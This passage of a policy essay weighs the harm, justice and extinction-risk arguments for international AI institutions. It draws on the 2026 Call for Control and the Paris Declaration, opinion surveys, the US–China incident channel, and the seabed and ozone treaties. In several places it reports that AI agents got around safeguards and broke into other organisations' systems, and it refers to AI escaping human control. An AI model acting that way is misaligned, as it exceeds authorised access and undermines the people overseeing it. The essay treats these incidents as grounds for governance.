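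Some campaigners give many reasons at once for limiting AI. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* warns that AI could soon far surpass human abilities, which could worsen the risks of engineered pandemics, disinformation, mass unemployment and human rights violations. These dangers don't all support a prohibition. A government worried about pandemics might reasonably forbid certain models, but one worried about unemployment would do better to start with retraining and benefits for people who lose their jobs.

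### Secure premises and strong conclusions

The cross-border harm case assumes little, so it is hard to refute but can't justify very much. We know that an AI agent entered a foreign government's portal. It is likely, but less certain, that such agents will often do serious damage abroad, and it is disputed whether they will one day cause a worldwide disaster. A government that relies on the prediction of worldwide disaster can defend a much stronger institution, but it is more likely to be wrong.

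A reporting system that cost $100 million a year would pay for itself if it prevented one $1 billion disaster every ten years. A cap on training that cost the world economy $100 billion a year would have to prevent a $1 trillion disaster in the same period. The incidents so far make the smaller disaster plausible, but the case for the cap has to rely on a forecast.

The case for an institution is stronger if more than one argument supports it. If two independent arguments have probabilities *a* and *b* of being sound, the chance that at least one is sound is 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*), as calculated earlier. The figures below are invented and leave out the weaker kinds of support. The argument from harm gets a lower figure for testing than for reporting because tests are more expensive and nobody yet knows how to make them reliable.

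| Institution | *a* | *b* | At least one sound | If the extinction-risk argument fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | 0.9 (harm) | 0.3 (extinction) | 0.93 | 0.9 |
| Mandatory testing | 0.6 (harm) | 0.3 (extinction) | 0.72 | 0.6 |
| Verified limits on training | none | 0.3 (extinction) | 0.3 | 0 |
| Capacity-building fund | 0.5 (justice) | 0.2 (harm) | 0.6 | 0.6 |

If the extinction-risk argument fails, the case for reporting hardly changes, but the limits on training lose their only support. The case for the fund is unaffected, but it too depends on a disputed claim, this one about justice. If statists are right that we don't owe foreigners equality, the fund's figure falls from 0.6 to 0.2.

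A second argument adds (1 − *a*)*b* to the total, which is only 0.03 for reporting but 0.12 for testing. A further argument therefore adds most where the existing one is weak.

The arguments from harm and from extinction risk are not independent, since an incident like the one at Hugging Face makes both more probable. We therefore know only that the total lies between the larger of *a* and *b* and their sum, up to a maximum of 1. For testing, that range is 0.6 to 0.9.

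Different institutions can also share a name. Tests for escape and tests in neglected languages are both called testing, but combining the probabilities of the arguments for them exaggerates the case for either. The formula also leaves out reasons against an institution, such as the conflict between wider access to AI and tighter restrictions on it. So a second argument can only raise the total, even if the people who make it would oppose the first argument's conclusion.

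A low probability can still justify action. An engineer who thought a bridge had a 30% chance of collapsing would close it. If there were a 30% chance that only a cap could prevent extinction, a cap might be wise, even though the argument for it would probably be mistaken.

### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Governments issued two declarations on frontier AI in the autumn of 2026, and both ask mainly for institutions that the case based on cross-border harm can justify. Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, and Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" on 21 September. Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) reports that, a few days earlier, Støre told a news agency that governments would have stepped in if the heads of three arms manufacturers had said they were losing control of what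 they produced. He was comparing AI to any other dangerous product, and that comparison doesn't depend on AGI.

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), as published that day, has 22 signatories. Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission, and the others are leaders and foreign ministers from 20 countries: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the count had risen to 21 countries by 22 September and that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed. The page with Aguirre's statement of 24 September gives 22 countries for the day of the launch, perhaps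 by counting signatories. Without the United States and China, the signatories can have at most about 18% of the AI computing power added since 2022.

The opening paragraphs refer to AI systems that have recently got around safeguards and entered real systems without permission, which is a claim about past events. They also mention warnings that development could outpace our ability to manage the risks, a forecast that could come true without AGI. The words "AGI", "superintelligence" and "extinction" appear nowhere, although the UN Secretary-General had named runaway AI as one of "three existential threats" only days before the General Assembly opened.

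Justice appears in a single phrase of the opening, where the signatories promise to strengthen oversight "without widening the gap between countries" in access to AI's benefits. This promise requires little, since the signatories could keep it even if the gap stayed as wide as it is now, with most of the world's AI computing power in one country.

The first of the three demands is for companies to develop safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation. Anyone who believes that frontier models can do serious damage has enough reason to support it. But a company can't make testing mandatory for its rivals, so governments would also have to pass laws. Testing before deployment also wouldn't have stopped the kind of incident that the opening paragraphs describe.

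The second demand is addressed to governments and has two parts. The premise that harm crosses borders is enough to justify the first part, common standards and shared reports of serious incidents. The second part, that countries in all regions should have access to "scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation", sounds more like an appeal to equality, but it would mainly share the means of judging AI. The health ministry with the village clinics might learn how often the chatbot misses an infection and still have no money for a better one. The harm case is enough to justify sharing the means of judging AI, but someone who believes in fair shares would want much more.

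The third demand comes closest to the extinction-risk case. The signatories want UN member states to "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds. Such thresholds make sense only if danger increases with capability, but a threshold could be the ability to help make a biological weapon, which a model could have without being AGI. The signatories would need something like the danger of extinction to justify an institution that could halt training worldwide, but the one they propose would respond to a crossed threshold by convening states.

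### The Paris Declaration on AI safety and security

The second declaration came out of a meeting that President Macron hosted on 9 November. Governments have published different lists of who signed it. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states that day: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. It also lists ten companies and four civil society organisations, including Yoshua Bengio's LawZero. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also included Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It lists nine companies, which are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The Canadian list has these nine and Sakana AI.

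OpenAI and Hugging Face both signed the Paris Call four months after one company's agents hacked the other. China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The United States did not sign either, though its Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting.

The Paris text is longer and more technical than the Call. The table gives the least demanding premise that would support each of its main commitments.

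| Commitment | Premise it needs |
|---|---|
| A common framework for evaluating frontier models, covering cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control | Models can do serious harm abroad, through misuse or by acting against their developers' wishes |
| Evaluation methods and results that are more accessible to countries in different regions | The harm could occur in any country |
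| Published findings, except for sensitive ones, in a shared repository | Outsiders can use the findings to prevent harm |
| Strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise | Companies left to themselves may take too much risk |
| Clear legal responsibility for large-scale damage, including across borders | Victims abroad deserve protection too |
| Mechanisms for shutting models down, including during training and internal use | Models can do harm before release |
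| Attention to people who strip safeguards from models, while keeping the benefits of open development | Misuse is dangerous, and open models are valuable |
| Shared reports and early warnings of serious incidents | One country's incident can help others to avoid the next |
| Safe channels for whistleblowers | Companies may hide dangers that their staff know about |

None of these commitments depends on AGI or a duty of equality. This is true even of "loss of control", because the agents of June and July were not under full control, and people can want tests for such behaviour without calling those agents AGI. The commitment on shutdowns fits those incidents better than the Call's demand for testing before deployment, because the commitment covers models that a company uses only internally.

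On justice, the declaration opens with a wish for AI that is "widely available to all", but none of its commitments provides money, computing power or votes to achieve this. On extinction, it contains no cap on training and no agreed limit on acceptable risk. Stanciuc reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration is too weak, and much of the wording supports this. For example, developers will assist independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the parties will explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with reporting incidents. On cross-border damage, policymakers only "recognize the need" for clear legal responsibility, partly to give AI companies legal certainty. In September, Aguirre had asked for liability that would include criminal charges against executives whose systems cause significant harm.

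The published versions also differ by one word. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch text call for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification. The Canadian text leaves out "verification", possibly just because it follows an earlier draft. Verification matters little for a promise to share reports, but a limit on training would be almost useless without it, since a single developer who broke the limit in secret could endanger everyone.

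## Which reasons governments and the public accept

Inspectors can verify a limit on AI training only if governments let them in. Even a sound argument for such a limit may achieve nothing unless it persuades those governments or the voters who could pressure them. Researchers have studied what people want from AI rules and which warnings persuade them, but have not yet compared how persuasive people find the justice case and the extinction-risk case.

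### A survey experiment in seven countries

The largest study is a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between proposals whose features vary at random. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report on 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, who took part in December 2025. Each participant compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each on work, policing and warfare. The proposals varied in whether they aimed at people's safety or at innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write them, and whether they would apply nationally or internationally.

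A proposal's aim mattered most. People chose proposals for safety about 56% of the time and those for innovation about 44%. The preference for international over national rules was only about a quarter as large, at roughly three percentage points. It was modest for work and policing and stronger for warfare. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that warfare is where people see most clearly how one country's conduct affects others. If so, many people's thinking about international rules resembles the cross-border harm case, though nobody asked them for their reasons.

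Support for international rules also varied by country. Respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the UK preferred them to national rules, while Americans had no clear preference and Chinese respondents preferred national rules. Support was therefore weakest in the two countries with most of the world's new computing power.

Fear of AI does not seem to make people much more internationalist. Respondents who thought AI risky had a stronger preference for safety, but their perception of risk had less bearing on their views about the level at which AI should be regulated. International rules were also no more attractive when their aim was safety: the estimated change was −0.4 points, which could easily be due to chance. Support for international rules was stronger among people who already favoured working with other countries, even if that meant giving up some national sovereignty.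 Convincing voters that AI is dangerous may therefore lead them to demand stricter laws at home without increasing their support for a treaty.

About 39% of respondents failed a difficult attention check, but excluding them hardly changed the results. A more important limitation is that "people's safety against AI harms" could mean protection from a biased police camera or from an autonomous weapon, so a preference for safety is not evidence that people accept the argument from extinction risk.

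### Eighteen messages about AI

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), a smaller study, did test a message about extinction. It aimed to find out which warnings would lead people to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. Over two days in October 2025, 1,063 Americans judged 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, respondents chose the most and the least compelling of four messages picked at random, so each person saw each message about three times on average.

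Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk did worst overall and came last or second to last in most demographic groups, though they ranked fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues say that warnings of mortal danger once moved them to act, so they were probably not hoping for this result. They suggest that these messages did poorly because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to care about dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They concede that they have no direct experimental evidence that these tendencies explain the response to AI.

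Messages about harm to people's own jobs and families ranked above those about extinction, but inequality was also among the weaker themes, so the result doesn't favour the justice case. The ranking also doesn't show how many people each message persuaded, since one of the 18 has to come last even if all are persuasive. The test took place before OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' systems in 2026, and those break-ins may have made loss of control easier to imagine.

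Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about existential risk made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, but people who believe in a danger may still not sign a petition about it. Trippenbach and colleagues therefore recommend campaigning indirectly. For example, anger over a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot could lead to compulsory testing, independent audits and legal liability, and governments could later use the same rules against catastrophic risks. They admit that such a campaign might stop at parental controls. Even if it succeeded, it would more easily lead to testing than to a cap on training, because voters worried about chatbots and children have no obvious reason to want a cap.

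Public opinion may also have little effect on governments. Lundgren and Tallberg found that Americans prefer safety to innovation about as strongly as anyone, but describe American policy as emphasising innovation. One explanation is that few people base their vote on AI. Trippenbach and colleagues also describe a June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in the United States and four European countries, in which respondents ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment.

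### An experiment that would compare the two cases

We can't tell from either study whether justice or extinction is the better argument for a treaty. Lundgren and Tallberg varied the aim of the rules and who would make them, but never gave a reason for making them international. Trippenbach and colleagues varied the reasons, but asked about civic action in one country. An American who is unmoved by a message about inequality might still support giving Kenya a vote on AI.

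A better experiment would show everyone the same treaty and change only the argument for it. One group would read the justice case, a second the extinction-risk case, and a third the cross-border harm case. A fourth would read the justice and extinction-risk cases together, and a control group would read no argument. Everyone would then say whether their country should join, and whether it should still join if that raised their taxes or delayed new medicines.

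The researchers would have to repeat this with different treaties, because an argument from justice might raise support for a fund but lower it for a cap on training, and an average across both would hide the difference. They would also need to include poor countries, which neither existing study covers well. The larger study includes South Africa and India, but no country like the one with the village clinics.

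Such a study would have to be large. Researchers would need nearly 1,600 people in each group, or about 8,000 per country for five groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between two groups at the usual 5% significance level. For a three-point difference, about the size of the average preference for international rules, they would need nearly 4,400 per group. Even a study of that size would show only what persuades the public. Ministers and their advisers decide whether to sign, and they may respond to different arguments.

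### The Paris statement and later texts

The statements governments sign are better evidence of what they will accept, though not always of their reasons. In February 2025, a summit in Paris produced a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI that comes closer to the justice case than most international texts on AI. More than 60 countries signed it, including China, India and France, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused (Kulkarni 2026, *AI must serve humanity, not endanger it*).

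The two governments refused for different reasons. Vice President Vance warned against excessive regulation at the summit. The British government complained that the statement lacked practical detail on global governance and did too little about national security. Britain apparently wanted the statement to cover danger more fully, so its refusal was not simply a rejection of inclusion.

The table compares the response of three governments to that statement and to three declarations about safety.

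| Text | Main theme | United States | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Safety | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | Inclusion and sustainability | Declined | Declined | Signed |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | Control of frontier models | Not among the first signatories | Not among the first signatories | Not among the first signatories |
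| Paris Declaration, November 2026 | Safety and security | Did not sign | Signed | Did not sign |

The change of government explains the American record better than the change of theme does. The first two rows alone could suggest that the United States accepts arguments from danger and rejects arguments from justice, but Americans elected a new president in between, and his administration has since stayed out of both 2026 texts on safety as well.

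China's record is almost the reverse of Britain's after 2023, and each record fits that country's interests. China can present American export controls as a barrier to inclusion. Britain has one of the leading institutes for testing frontier models and gains influence when other countries rely on such tests.

Nine countries had joined the Paris Declaration on safety by the day after its launch, while about seven times as many backed the statement on inclusion. Countries can easily sign a broad appeal to fairness when it doesn't specify how much anyone must share. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) give an earlier example in *Global AI governance*. All members of the G20 support fairness in AI, but the EU was then preparing to ban some facial recognition on grounds of fairness, while China allowed systems that recognise people's ethnicity. They also report that by 2023 fewer than a quarter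 of the countries that backed UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI had worked with UNESCO to put it into practice.

### The UN debates of September 2026

The Center on International Cooperation reports that 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's annual debate in autumn 2026 mentioned AI, compared with only five delegations four years earlier. Control, accountability and equitable access were prominent themes, according to the UN's summary. Governments evidently see no need to choose between the justice case and worries about control, but we can't tell from a count of speeches which of these concerns they would spend money on.

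Events probably did more than arguments to put AI on the agenda. Euronews' *Leaders push for stronger AI safeguards at UN* (2026) attributes the attention to incidents in which AI escaped human control and to warnings from people inside the companies. The case for fair access had existed for years but had not by itself led to anything like 128 speeches.

On 23 September France, which held the presidency of the Security Council, convened ministers for the Council's first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable frontier AI, including loss of control. France's reasons had to concern danger, because the Council deals with threats to international peace and security, and unequal access to computing power isn't obviously one of them. The choice of forum therefore influences which arguments governments use. An appeal to equality has a natural majority in the General Assembly,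 where every country has a vote and most are not rich, but in the Security Council five countries, including the United States and China, have a veto.

The meeting was a briefing, so its outcome was not binding. The United States used it to reject global governance of AI, and two days later announced an agreement with China on AI.

### The US–China deal on AI incidents

The agreement came out of President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. The two governments promised to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents and to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits. Their public statements, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes, are almost identical, except that the Chinese one refers to "AI" and the American one to "Super Intelligence (SI)".

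President Trump agreed to an AI communication channel with China without accepting that AI could threaten humanity, the premise that distinguishes the extinction-risk case. The American wording mentions "super intelligence", but this is Trump's preferred name for AI of every kind. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reports that he has repeatedly dismissed this fear, while Xi said that the technology must develop under human control. Trump also said during the visit that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

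*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports a more modest stated reason for the talks. In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they were meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". If an AI agent built in California broke into a Chinese power company, Chinese officials might take it for an attack by the American government and retaliate, unless someone in Washington could quickly tell them otherwise. Both governments want to avoid that, whatever they think of AGI or equality.

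The deal was also part of a wider bargain. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first talks on AI took place within trade negotiations. Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the same summit extended a trade truce by two months and continued work on lower tariffs for about $30 billion of goods. A promise to talk about AI required little of either government and may have helped both leaders present the visit as a success.

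Trump and Xi went slightly further in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major military operations by itself. Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how this will work. The same week, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent saw no conflict between the two. He said in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) that the military agreement had nothing to do with competition.

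Rivals can evidently agree on measures that protect them both without weakening either. They have not agreed to anything that would require inspectors or slow their own developers down. Other countries got nothing directly from the deal. Neither government has promised to tell the country with the village clinics if an agent attacks its computers, though that country would benefit like everyone else if the channel prevented a war. An argument from mutual advantage leads us to expect this kind of pact.

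### The deep seabed

Governments have tried before to base an institution on the principle of fair shares. In 1970 the UN General Assembly declared that the seabed beyond national jurisdiction was the "common heritage of mankind". The potato-sized lumps of metal on it would belong to everybody, including countries that could never afford to mine them. To apply that principle, the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea provided for an International Seabed Authority that would license mining, limit production and share revenue. The Authority would also have its own mining company, and private miners would have to sell the company their technology on fair terms.

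President Reagan refused to sign the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, and most industrial countries did not join. By late 1993 sixty states had ratified it, enough to bring it into force a year later, but almost all were developing countries. Without the industrial countries, the International Seabed Authority, which the convention set up to manage seabed mining, would have had neither the money nor the technology to do much.

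Governments therefore rewrote the seabed rules in a July 1994 agreement. It dropped the compulsory transfer of technology, the limits on production and the duty to finance the authority's mining company. It also guaranteed a seat on the authority's council to the country with the largest economy, which was the United States. Most rich countries then joined, and the convention now has about 170 parties. The US Senate never approved the convention, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up American permits for mining the international seabed.

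This history is a warning for the justice case, because the countries with the technology waited until they got better terms, and the most powerful one stayed out even then. But common heritage remained the governing principle, every member still has a seat in the authority's assembly, and the authority must still share revenue fairly. An argument from justice led to a nearly universal institution, though it was weaker than its founders wanted. Lower metal prices and the turn towards free markets after the Cold War also contributed to the retreat.

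A similar bargain over AI would probably be harder. Nobody was earning money from the deep seabed in 1982, so its rules gave away only hypothetical profits. AI companies already have chips, customers and revenue.

### The ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol addressed a shared danger and offered help to poorer countries, and it worked much better. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet radiation. In 1985 scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later governments agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, before scientists were certain that CFCs had caused the hole.

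Poorer countries had ten more years to comply, but China and India still did not join. They argued that rich countries had done most of the damage and should pay for the alternatives. They also had bargaining power, because their hundreds of millions of new refrigerators could have undone the cuts made elsewhere. In 1990 the parties created a fund to cover poorer countries' extra costs, with $160 million for the first three years and up to $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Every UN member now belongs to the treaty.

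The danger justified the limits, while fairness and bargaining power together explain the fund. Both reasons were needed, because rich countries would have had little interest in paying for refrigerators in other countries without the danger, and China and India might have stayed out if they had not been offered money.

Supporters of a combined case for AI governance can take some encouragement from the Montreal Protocol, especially because governments acted before the science was complete. But the conditions were unusually favourable. Scientists could measure the ozone layer, a few companies made most CFCs, and the largest of them, DuPont, expected to sell substitutes. The American government also had a selfish reason to join, because it calculated that the treaty's benefits to Americans would be many times the costs.

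Like CFCs, AI has few major producers, but there is no agreed way to measure the risk of losing control and no harmless substitute for a more capable model. The country with the village clinics also lacks the bargaining power that China and India had in 1990, because it can't undo other countries' restraint unless it hosts a dangerous developer.

### Whether power politics sets the limit

Roberts and colleagues think rivalry and weak institutions limit what governments can agree on more than a shortage of good arguments does. States see AI as a source of economic and military advantage, no authority above them can enforce an agreement, and the existing international bodies are slow and overlap. They therefore think a new body with the powers of the International Atomic Energy Agency is unlikely. They recommend better coordination among existing institutions, much as climate policy moved towards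 action at many levels after the failed Copenhagen conference of 2009.

Chatham House, the British foreign-policy institute, is more pessimistic. It considers binding coordination on many aspects of AI nearly impossible at present, because the United States and China are competing for supremacy and middle powers such as Britain are counting on AI for growth. It expects rapid progress only once the harm from inaction becomes too great to ignore, probably after a crisis. The Chernobyl disaster led to new international rules on nuclear safety, and the 2008 financial crisis led to stronger capital requirements for banks.

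The record since 2025 mostly supports this view. The United States refused both texts about inclusion and texts about safety, and the one agreement it made with China protects both countries and requires little of either. The timing also fits, because the deal and the Security Council meeting followed the break-ins by OpenAI's agents. Governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents five months after Chernobyl. The US–China channel is similar but much looser, and the incidents before it were far smaller.

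But a crisis doesn't determine how governments respond. Chatham House itself says that crises have often produced governance, but not reliably good governance. Officials in a hurry tend to use whatever plan is ready, so arguments made years earlier can influence what they choose. If an AI agent escaped, plans for reporting and control would gain support. Unequal access rarely produces a single alarming event, though it can become a scandal in an emergency. After rich countries bought most of the first COVID-19 vaccines, members of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic agreement in 2025 that aims to make access fairer, but they left many of the terms for sharing vaccines to a later annex.

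Reasons also affect how governments use their power, because what a government sees as its interest depends partly on what it believes. American officials who came to believe in the danger of extinction would have a selfish reason to accept a verified limit. Roberts and colleagues observe that a consensus on the existential risk from nuclear weapons helped to create the nuclear institutions, and that no such consensus exists for AI. Trump's dismissal of the danger suggests that this is still true in the United States, where it matters most. If powerful governments believed the extinction-risk case, it could change what they want, whereas accepting the justice case would mostly mean settling for less than they could get.

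Rivalry also restricts some institutions much more than others. A worldwide cap on training fails if the United States or China refuses it. A fund for poorer countries could operate without either, though with less money. The UN created its scientific panel despite American opposition, and twenty willing governments could start paying for better chatbots in village clinics next year. So advocates of the justice case face the most opposition when they demand a share of what American companies own, and much less when they ask other rich countries to contribute money.
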